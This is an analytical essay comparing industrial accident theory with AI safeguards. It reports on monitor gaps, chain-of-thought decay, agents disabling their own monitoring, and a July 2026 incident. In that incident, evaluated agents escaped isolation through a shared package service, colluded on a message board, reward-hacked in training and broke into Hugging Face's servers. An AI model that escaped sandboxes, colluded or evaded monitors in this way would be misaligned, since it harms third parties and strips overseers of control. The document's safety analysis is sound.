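The damage was easy to repair. The models still contained the information, but fine-tuning had changed how they represented it. In a separate set of trials, Duan found that a realignment that needs no labelled examples repaired all 111 of the degraded probes that needed it. But a company will only realign a probe if it knows that the probe has degraded. The models had about 2 and 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not carry over to the much larger models that leading companies run. Monitors that read text depend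 less on one model's internals, but they can also miss a new model's way of doing things.

### Gaps in coverage as uses grow

A monitor can work perfectly and still miss an action if it isn't connected to the place where the action happens. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company's main internal monitoring covered most of its staff's use of agents but only a small sample of some other traffic. It did not cover most evaluations. It also did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but that stage had a separate monitor.

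Claude broke into other organisations' real systems during evaluations. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident in the company's account dated from April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

A clearer case concerns misuse rather than loss of control. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic wrote that an earlier risk assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its estimate of the risk in February from very low to low. A few contractors had also exploited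 a flaw to use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

Coverage can also depend on a technical choice that seems unrelated to safety. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, the system monitors requests sent through one of the company's programming interfaces but not those sent through another, although other safety checks still apply. Even on the monitored interface, the system can stop a conversation automatically only if the request uses certain methods of preserving context. Otherwise it can only send an alert. A programmer who rewrites an application to use a different interface might therefore unintentionally remove a barrier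 or reduce it to detection alone.

### Alert overload and changing filters

Monitors raise more flags as use grows, but the number of people who read them may not increase. In Anthropic's system, a second stage discarded about 95% of the flags from one of the monitors, and researchers reviewed roughly 50 cases a week by hand. If the number of flags doubles but the researchers' review time doesn't, the company must filter more strictly or leave some cases unread.

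Anthropic tested this stage by adding five transcripts from an internal exercise to a day's traffic, and four of them reached the researchers. It also reported that it regularly updated the filters without measuring how this affected what they missed. Each update could therefore cause part of the chain to miss cases it used to catch, without anyone noticing. On two occasions when Claude accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, the monitor flagged the action but the later stages did not pass it on, probably because they focused on more serious risks. Testing the monitor alone would not have revealed this failure.

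### Safeguards switched off for testing

AI developers sometimes bypass safeguards to find out what a model can do without them, as OpenAI did for the July 2026 evaluations that a later section examines. Like the switch on Piper Alpha's pumps, the bypass has a legitimate purpose. It becomes dangerous if it lasts longer than the test or covers more than the test needs. In software, a bypass may be one line in a settings file, and a programmer who copies the file for another project copies the bypass too. The person running the new project may not know there is a safeguard to restore.

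### Written reasoning that becomes less informative

Monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT) can become less effective even when their software and coverage stay the same. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this reasoning can reveal an intention to misbehave. On hard tasks, models need to write down intermediate steps because they cannot hold a long chain of reasoning internally. On easier tasks, they often write their thoughts down anyway, but only out of habit, which training can change.

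Several ordinary kinds of training could make a model's written reasoning less informative. If developers reward only correct final answers, the reasoning may drift from readable English. If they reward reasoning that is short or looks acceptable, the model may learn to leave out whatever looks bad. Rewards for the final answer can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues add that new designs might let models reason at length without writing anything.

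Some of this training has happened by mistake. Anthropic's policy was to hide the written reasoning from the programs that assign rewards. In its April update, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to these programs in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos Preview. These episodes involved office work, operating a computer through its screen, and some science and engineering tasks. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

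Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. In one test, the model had to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic thinks the error plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets, but a more capable model might have improved on this test anyway.

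A simple audit would probably have found the fault. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, suggests inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward programs received. If 8% of samples have the fault, the chance that none of the 100 has it is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. But a separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, and an audit of 100 would miss an error that rare at least 99% of the time. For rare faults, Redwood proposes an automated check that alters the reasoning in recorded episodes and tests whether the reward changes.

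OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it by building a system to scan its past training runs. Redwood examined the company's evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's standard measure of how well monitors can read its models stayed fairly constant over the affected training. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the mistake had caused. The remaining concern was that a model might have learned to leave out something rare, such as a hostile goal that would otherwise appear in one episode in a thousand. An average score might not reflect that omission, even though such rare signs are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

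A proof test can also miss this type of decay. If engineers test the monitor on recordings of an older model's misbehaviour, it will catch the misbehaviour as reliably as before, because the older model wrote its intentions down. They need fresh examples from the current model. The decay may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models specifically for informative reasoning improved monitoring, including in models where it had already deteriorated. Whether the improvement survives further training is still uncertain.

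### Change control when agents make the changes

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that coding agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during routine work (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). The company said the behaviour could be an example of what it called "benign" over-persistence, in which an agent pursues its task too stubbornly. It said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation and was developing tests to find out whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

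Buncefield's operator neglected change control when it replaced the switch. Under change control, before anyone alters safety-critical equipment, someone else reviews the effect on safety and decides what to retest. A company can adopt this practice before OpenAI settles on an explanation. It can require a named person to approve any change that affects a monitor, and then check that a known bad action still raises an alert.

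The explanation does affect how strong the control has to be. An over-persistent agent resembles the contractors who left off the padlock, and a rule that holds its change for approval should usually be enough. An agent that tends to evade monitoring might look for a change the rule does not cover, so the company would have to enforce the rule with permissions the agent cannot edit. The formulas would also underestimate the risk, because they depend on demands arriving at random, and such an agent might disable the monitor just before doing something the monitor should catch.

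### Whether red-teaming is a proof test

AI companies often check their safeguards by red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses. Like a proof test, red-teaming can reveal faults before a real demand does. But a proof test of a valve checks for a definite list of failures and gives a clear result, since the valve either closes in time or does not. If red-teamers find nothing, the safeguard may be sound, or they may have lacked the skill or time to find its faults.

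Red-teaming doesn't return the safeguard to a known state either. In an exercise Anthropic described in April, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the company's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic had patched some of them by the time of the report, and none was as severe as weaknesses it already knew about. The exercise was useful, but a maintenance crew could not sign off a valve on that basis. Weaknesses that nobody finds or repairs belong to the second term in the formula for incomplete tests. They remain until something like an overhaul removes them, and a monitor may never have an overhaul. Each patch also has some chance of breaking something.

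Automation can make red-teaming much more frequent. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attack on its biological weapons classifiers in all 24 comparisons. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the public contests that produced the human attacks had taken weeks to months. At that speed, a company could red-team a safeguard after every major change. Testing that often shortens τ, but it raises *c* only if the system finds kinds of weakness that people had missed.

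Fixed sets of test cases are closer to a proof test, because engineers can repeat them exactly and compare the results. OpenAI has published such a set to measure how well monitors can read a model's reasoning, and has added results for several older models, so a decline between releases should be visible. When Anthropic changed the design of its internal monitor, the monitor caught 100% of synthetic dangerous transcripts, up from 92%, but it caught only five of seven real cases of reckless or insecure behaviour, down from six. Seven cases are too few to show a decline, but a company that tracked only the synthetic set would have had no reason to check for one.

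If a new monitor fails its tests, engineers can reinstall the exact previous version, whereas a repaired valve never quite returns to its original condition. But the previous version's test results no longer show that it works if the model being monitored is new, or if staff have started using agents for work that those tests did not cover.

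## How production pressure wears barriers down

At the plants described so far, people knew about many of the weaknesses before the accident. Buncefield's supervisors, for example, knew that the gauge kept sticking. The usual explanation for why such weaknesses persist is production pressure, in which schedules, costs and competition discourage people from spending time and money on safety. Failure rates and test intervals cannot explain their persistence.

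Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and James Reason wrote the best-known accounts of how production pressure works. In all three, people doing their normal jobs can create the conditions for a disaster without deciding to take a reckless risk. Rasmussen looked mainly at working habits, Vaughan at what counts as acceptable risk, and Reason at how managers divide money and time.

### Rasmussen's invisible boundary

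*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space that has three boundaries: bankruptcy, intolerable workload and unsafe operation. Managers push for efficiency, which moves work away from bankruptcy. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from overload. Both tend to move it closer to unsafe operation. This can happen without anyone planning it, because people vary how they do a task from day to day and keep the variations that save effort or money.

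Layers of protection make the safety boundary hard to see. When somebody disables one barrier, the others still work, so nothing visible happens. Whether a shortcut is safe depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other barriers. Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had added equipment to the ship, let overloaded trucks and too many passengers aboard, and put the crew under time pressure. Each was trying to be cost-effective in one part of the business, and none could see how their decisions combined.

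At the fuel depot, years without an overflow reveal little about whether the shut-off works. By the earlier calculation, the tank overflows about once in a thousand years with the shut-off working and once in a hundred years with it disabled. But disabling it lowers the chance of getting through ten years without an overflow only from 99% to about 90%. If a new manager starts out thinking the shut-off is as likely to work as not, ten years without an overflow should raise that estimate only from 50% to 52%. Meanwhile, the money saved on maintenance appears in the accounts every year.

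Rasmussen therefore expected layered defences to degrade systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. Safety campaigns help only while they continue, and people tend to use up any extra margin engineers add. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it.

### Vaughan's normalisation of deviance

On 28 January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching in such cold weather, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission's report gave the impression that the managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule.

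In *Theorizing disaster*, the sociologist Vaughan (2004) describes starting out with the same view. Vaughan had picked the accident as an example of organisational misconduct, but dropped that idea in the thirteenth month of research, after finding that the supposed violations had followed NASA's rules. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and allowed an exception. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on the boosters' charts and compared the launches to Russian roulette. The safety procedure required those words, and Vaughan found them on the charts for other parts of the shuttle too.

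The standard for acceptable damage had shifted. When O-rings came back damaged, engineers treated this as a sign of danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The next shuttle returned safely, and the damage they had accepted became the precedent for the next review. Over several years, they accepted more and more damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Production pressure affected which problems seemed urgent. A booster manager told Vaughan that he had spent far more time each day on parachutes than on the joints, because a booster whose parachute failed sank and was expensive to lose, while a damaged O-ring had no serious economic consequences. Both engineers and managers took compromises between cost, schedule and safety for granted. The reviews that should have caught the joint problem also lost information as they moved up the hierarchy. Thick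 packs of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level were cut to two pages and ten minutes for the top level.

An auditor who checked whether NASA followed its procedures might therefore have found little wrong. This separates Vaughan's account from Rasmussen's, in which practice drifts away from the written rules.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) instead emphasise that a few engineers repeatedly warned about low temperatures, and that pressure at NASA and the contractor kept their warnings from determining the decision. On that reading, giving those engineers a veto would have helped. But if the engineers agreed until the last night that the joints were an acceptable risk, as Vaughan found, they would have left a veto unused for years.

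### Reason's competition for resources

Reason (1990) argued in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* that every organisation has to divide limited money, equipment, people and time between production and safety. The two goals are compatible in the long run but compete in the short run. He argued that production tends to win because spending on it has more certain results, and managers see those results quickly and clearly. Spending on safety mostly produces an absence of accidents, which could also be due to luck.

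Reason later described a cycle in the book chapter *In Search of Safety*. A serious accident or a frightening near miss prompts managers to spend more on protection, but after a while they "forget to be afraid" and move the resources back to production. Rasmussen's model doesn't include this cycle, although a safety campaign that ends would have a similar effect.

Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, also thought that an organisation's culture was the most likely shared cause of barrier failures, because barriers are spread across the organisation and only something equally widespread can weaken them all. A company that always puts output first may postpone valve repairs, shorten operators' training and put off replacing an old alarm. These barriers have no component in common, so a search for shared parts would not reveal the shared cause. Reason cites Barings, a London bank that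 collapsed in 1995 after its managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds in its Singapore office were unaccounted for. The treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, "But there was always something else more pressing".

### Hindsight and how to test the accounts

An investigator can usually describe the same accident in the terms of all three accounts. They do make different predictions, though.

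| Account | What investigators should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Practice moves away from the rules over time, most where pressure is strong and the boundary is hard to see | Practice stays the same for years under strong pressure, with nobody working to hold it there |
| Vaughan | A series of decisions, each within the rules, that accept a little more risk than before | The standard never moved, or the decision makers privately thought the risk unacceptable |
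| Reason | Resources for safety rise after accidents and fall in quiet periods | Resources do not follow this pattern, or nobody could have identified the weaknesses beforehand |

Reason accepted the last of these tests, writing that the idea would fail if hidden weaknesses could be found only by looking back from a particular accident. The loss of another shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, after Vaughan's study was published, counts in her favour. Foam had broken off and struck the wing, and NASA had come to accept foam strikes on earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* calls the study prescient because of this accident.

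Critics can still object that investigators look for causes already knowing that an accident happened. Almost every company has deadlines and budget cuts, so finding them before an accident is little evidence that they caused it, unless they are rarer at companies that had no accident. Rasmussen similarly argued that workers adapt rules so often that after any accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one.

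Before the near-disaster on the Norwegian platform Snorre A in November 2004, the company had planned a risk review of its work on a damaged well, according to SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*. The rig was ready two days early, and the company cancelled the review and started work to avoid leaving it idle. The plan exposed the well to a reservoir pressure of up to 325 bar, but the backup barrier was rated for only 94. Gas later escaped under the platform, but the crew regained control and nobody was hurt. The company clearly gave up a safeguard to save money, but there is no evidence that the planners had noticed the flaw in the plan, and SINTEF does not claim that the review would have caught it.

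Comparing workplaces gives better evidence than studying accidents alone. SINTEF describes research by Mathilde Bourrier on maintenance at two French and two American nuclear plants. Workers at one of the French plants adjusted procedures without telling management. Workers at the American plants followed procedures strictly and asked for help when one did not fit. The American plants had engineers or foremen available to get the procedure changed, while the French plant did not. So drift is not inevitable, but preventing it may be expensive. Diablo Canyon, one of the American plants, had very high operating costs because it employed so many people.

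### Texas City: cost cuts and good injury figures

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a drum and stack that opened into the air, and its vapour exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or near trailers parked close to the drum, and 180 were injured.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that at 1:04 p.m. the tower held 158 feet of liquid while the control system showed 7.9 feet. The level instrument covered only the bottom of the tower and was badly calibrated, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. Operators had also filled the tower beyond the instrument's range in most earlier startups, so a practice that looks reckless after the explosion was routine for them.

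The site also had earlier warnings about the drum. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of BP Texas City Refinery Disaster Continues* lists eight releases of flammable vapour from it between 1994 and 2004, two of them with fires. After one release in 1994, a superintendent was supposed to have someone analyse whether the drum was adequate, but nobody finished the analysis or checked that it had been done.

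BP acquired the refinery when it merged with Amoco, and BP's chief executive soon ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries. According to the NZ Herald, executives ordered another 25% cut in 2004, despite growing safety warnings and fatal accidents at the site. Internal documents recorded the danger before the explosion, which is the best evidence that criticism of the cuts doesn't rely on hindsight. An audit in 2003 described the condition of infrastructure and assets as poor, and a list of key risks for 2005 included the entry "Texas City kills someone".

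BP disputed that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesperson quoted in EHS Today's *CSB* said the company's own investigation had not identified budget decisions as a root cause. The Board's chair, Carolyn Merritt, maintained that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had caused a progressive deterioration. The documents support Merritt's general point, because managers knew the plant was in poor condition and cut spending anyway. BP's narrower claim about root causes is difficult to refute, because it is harder to show that a particular cut prevented the repair of a particular instrument.

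The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, examined why BP's managers had not been more worried. It concluded that BP had greatly improved its personal injury rates and had mistaken this for evidence of acceptable process safety, according to a statement reported in CBS News' *Independent Report Criticizes BP's Safety*. Injury rates mostly count frequent accidents such as falls and cuts, so a refinery can halve them with better boots and handrails while its alarms deteriorate. The Board criticised the federal workplace safety agency for a similar mistake, concentrating its inspections on sites with high injury rates, according to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*. A later section covers indicators that measure process safety separately.

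Rewarding the wrong measure can even damage a barrier directly. James Reason describes Victorian warships whose captains were promoted for keeping their ships gleaming. Their crews polished the watertight doors so much that the doors no longer kept water out.

### Deepwater Horizon: a dispute about motives

BP also operated the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico. The well blew out on 20 April 2010 while the crew of the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was preparing to leave it. Eleven people died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. Company executives were visiting the rig that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that caused anyone to miss work.

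BP's own investigation found that eight barriers had failed. Oil and gas got past the cement around the bottom of the well and the barriers inside the pipe there. The crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed this, did not notice gas entering the well until it was rising towards the rig, and then failed to regain control. They sent the gas through a separator, which released it over the rig, and the fire and gas system did not prevent it from igniting. Finally, the blowout preventer did not seal the well. The investigators found two dormant faults in it: a weak battery in one control unit and a defective valve in the other.

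The well was nearly six weeks behind schedule, and each extra day cost about a million dollars. The presidential commission on the spill, which reported in January 2011, listed nine decisions that had increased the risk and found that most had saved time. One was to send home a team that could have tested the cement. Yet the commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said two months earlier that investigators had found no case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. BP's written plan called for the cement test only if the crew lost fluid while pumping the cement, and the crew believed they had lost none. In 2014, a federal judge nevertheless ruled that BP had been grossly negligent, partly because the desire to save time and money had driven its decisions.

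Bartlit and the commission may both have been right. If schedule pressure influences which options people consider reasonable, nobody has to choose openly between money and safety. Cancelling the cement test followed a written rule, as the waivers at NASA did. But this explanation is too easy to apply, because investigators can always infer a pressure that nobody noticed. A fairer test would also count how often the same team chose the slower, safer option.

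### Signs of erosion at AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed it to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the revision narrowed when the company would delay a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, promising to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies give in to the incentives and could have avoided the race by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

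This is clear evidence of competitive pressure, because the company's lead over its rivals is now an explicit condition. But it does not closely resemble drift, which happens unannounced. Anthropic published the new condition, so outsiders could object to it at once. The company also accepted a large loss to keep a different commitment. Axios reports that Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the department hours later.

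OpenAI had made a related change in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In the same month, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models for dangerous abilities now had days instead of months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The shorter testing time alone does not show whether the tools had improved or the testing had become less careful.

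Barriers may also be eroding in everyday uses of AI. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies increasingly let unreliable model output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so they relax or skip human oversight, reasoning that "it worked last time." Rehberger warns that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for robust security. The depot's ten quiet years illustrate the same mistake, which is worse when there are attackers because they can wait until a system is worth attacking.

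Willison explains the normalisation of deviance as what happens when organisations get away with ignoring safety protocols. The engineers Vaughan studied had followed their protocols, so this popular version is closer to Rasmussen's drift. Rehberger's argument would be stronger with figures for how much human approval companies had removed and how reliable their models were at the time.

Kroll and colleagues list organisational hazards from past disasters and give each an AI counterpart. For incentives, they describe companies that reward releases and growth but give safety reviewers no veto. For permanent rush, they cite the idea of an AI race and test versions that customers come to depend on. For "no bad news", they cite companies sidelining research on harms. These are plausible suspicions, but Kroll and colleagues don't measure how common the practices are at the leading AI companies.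 Their most useful point is that an official critic inside a company who lacks independence, information or influence may only create an appearance of scrutiny. Permission to object helps little unless the company has agreed beforehand that certain objections will be decisive.

### Decisions that went against the pressure

The strongest evidence against steady erosion is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due out in October, which Reuters reported in September 2026. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market because of a test result, which is what a company under production pressure should find hardest to do.

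However, the decision also fits Reason's cycle. It came two months after the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, when fear of another incident should be strongest. Reason's account predicts that such strictness will fade if the next year is quiet, so it is too early to tell whether it will last. OpenAI's decision in June 2026 not to stop an evaluation, which the next section examines, is closer to the everyday choices that the three accounts describe.

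Some people inside the companies have asked for the pressure itself to be reduced. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a general pause, but in November he proposed legislation in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2". The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

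The letter and the essay show that staff and executives can speak openly about the danger, which counts against a culture of "no bad news". They also confirm that the pressure is real, since people who could easily slow down alone would not need a law. In Rasmussen's terms, a rule that binds every company would make caution less likely to put any one of them out of business. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would use regulation to serve the industry's interests. Even if he is right about who would benefit, the rule could reduce the pressure.

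### Relaxed on evidence or relaxed on cost

Companies should sometimes relax safeguards. A classifier that blocks thousands of harmless requests and catches nothing that another layer misses may not be worth keeping. But companies are most likely to look for evidence against the safeguards that cost them most, so finding some evidence is not enough to justify relaxing one. An outsider should ask whether the company would have accepted equally strong evidence for doing something expensive.

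According to Kroll and colleagues, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test that showed a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, rising rates forced the bank to sell bonds at a loss, and it collapsed after a run on its deposits. The warning sign was the timing of the change, just after an unwelcome result, because on paper the change could have passed for an improvement to the model.

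An outsider would need several kinds of record to make this judgement about an AI company.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| The standard for relaxing the safeguard, dated before the tests | Whether the evidence met the standard or the company moved the standard |
| Every test result, including failures and repeated runs | Whether the company selected the favourable results |
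| Launch dates, costs and rivals' releases discussed at the time | Whether the change solved a commercial problem |
| Objections, the replies to them, and who could have stopped the change | Whether critics had any power |
| All changes over a year or more, stricter as well as looser | Whether evidence also leads to expensive decisions |
| Results after the change, and the conditions for reversing it | Whether anyone would notice a mistake |

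The most useful record for judging OpenAI's shorter testing time would be a trial in which the old and new processes examined the same model. If the automated tests found everything that people had found in months, the change was justified, regardless of what it saved. Anthropic regularly updated its filters without measuring what they missed, so they can't be judged in a similar way until someone measures that.

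Anthropic's new condition for delay is different because it depends on the company's lead, not on how dangerous a model is. Test results for the model therefore cannot justify the condition. Anthropic argues that the world would be no safer if it delayed alone, and the relevant evidence is what competitors do when one company holds back. Researchers could study whether rivals responded to the shelving of Astra by bringing their own releases forward, keeping to their plans or running further tests.

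OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. An outsider would need both models' results on the same alignment tests, and the pass mark in force at each release, to tell whether the model had improved or the company had lowered its standard.

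## The July 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, barrier by barrier

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

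Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour separately. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had intended to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

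### What staff saw and what the agents were doing

The dates in OpenAI's report show how far the agents were ahead of the staff.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI's staff saw or did | What the agents were doing |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents in training runs had been leaving each other messages since 12 May |
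| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required | Agents had gained administrator access to an internal service the day before |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found the compromise, took the service offline and began repairs | Agents had held administrator access for nine days |
| 7 July | Evaluations resumed | Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July |
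| 11–13 July | Staff did not know of the intrusion | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data | Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems |
| 19–20 July | An alert on the 19th led staff to stop the evaluations. On the 20th, they linked the agents to the intrusion | On the 19th, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster |

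OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the intrusion into Hugging Face. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI staff linked this activity to Hugging Face a day later, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company.

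If the top event is an agent's first completed action outside its limits, it happened in May, more than six weeks before the intrusion. For the evaluations that restarted in July, it happened on 8 July, three days before the intrusion. Either way, the alerts, repairs and shutdown that followed belong on the right side of the bowtie diagram.

Whether this was AI loss of control depends on what it means to be unable to stop a system. For more than eleven days in July, agents acted outside their limits, and nobody stopped them because the people who could have didn't understand what was happening. Staff were able to end the evaluations once they decided to. The definition should still include this episode, because people can't promptly stop something they don't know about, but a system that kept running after a stop command would be much worse.

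### The safeguards one by one

| Safeguard | Intended function | State at the time | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Make agents less likely to act outside their limits | Training had rewarded some of the behaviour | A more dangerous hazard, not a failed barrier |
| Classifiers against hacking | Block dangerous requests and answers | Switched off so that the test could measure full ability | Bypass |
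| Product instructions and automatic review of actions | Remind agents of their limits and hold risky actions | Not applied to these evaluations | Absent |
| Network isolation | Keep agents off the internet | In place, but it depended on a shared service that had internet access | Common cause |
| Separate credentials | Limit what each agent can reach and change | Many workloads used the same credential until early July | Common cause |
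| Monitors of written reasoning | Spot misbehaviour and alert staff | Focused on other work, mainly internal coding | Absent |
| Security monitoring | Detect intruders | Raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, but none for the Hugging Face intrusion | Partial detection |
| Authority to stop | Turn an alert into action | No clear rule on who could stop or restart a run | Incomplete barrier |
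| Incident response | Repair the damage and close the gap | Closed the known route in early July but left another | Incomplete repair |

The classifiers were bypassed for a legitimate purpose. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, confirms that the reasoning monitors did not run on these evaluations either. Staff did not have to switch the monitors off, because they did not cover this workload. A list of the safeguards that staff had switched off for the test would therefore have included the classifiers but not the monitors.

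Without classifiers or review of actions, isolation was the only barrier left that could stop an agent before it acted outside its limits. The frequency of the top event was therefore the frequency of attempts multiplied by the probability that the isolation would fail.

Agents frequently tried to get past the isolation. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, let some of them work for days, and gave many of them tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox. Removing the impossible tasks would have reduced the demands on the isolation without adding any barrier.

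The gaps may also have had a common cause. OpenAI applied fewer safeguards to research than to its products, and apparently relied on isolation to contain whatever happened. If so, its trust in isolation explains why several other layers were missing, and all the gaps mattered at once when isolation failed. In November, OpenAI said the incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models (EconoTimes, *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, 2026).

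### One service behind several barriers

Some tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents fetch it from an internal package service, which downloaded it from the internet. This was partly a security measure, since the alternative was to let every sandbox contact outside sources directly.

But the isolation then depended on the package service as well as the network controls. On 9 July, the network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, as they should have. The agent then got out through the package service.

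The separation between agents depended on the same service. OpenAI had given many workloads a shared credential for it, and agents with that credential could leave files for other agents to find. They did not have to exploit a flaw to set up the first message board.

Once agents could communicate, their restraint was no longer independent either, because messages from some agents influenced what others were willing to do, including some that had hesitated. A single service therefore connected three barriers that OpenAI needed to be independent: isolation from the internet, separation between agents, and each agent's own reluctance to misbehave.

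The package service should count as a separate component, like the hydraulic unit behind the Norwegian shutdown valves. Attaching more sandboxes to it would not have made the isolation safer, because each one gave another agent a chance to find a way out, and an agent that succeeded could tell the rest.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI found that training had rewarded its research model for some of the behaviour that alignment training should have discouraged. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward.

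When OpenAI later searched the written reasoning from one of the model's training runs, it found that agents had probed the systems around them more often as the run went on. Agents had also communicated without permission. The overall rate stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the unauthorized communication carried over from training in which agents worked together through an approved tool.

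The research model was in training during the weeks when isolation was already failing and agents could reach the message board and the internet through the package service. Responders rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the messages but could not undo what the model had learned. This was partly a cascading failure, because a hole in an outer barrier gave the model practice in misbehaviour, and the evaluations then put the same model behind outer barriers that were still weak.

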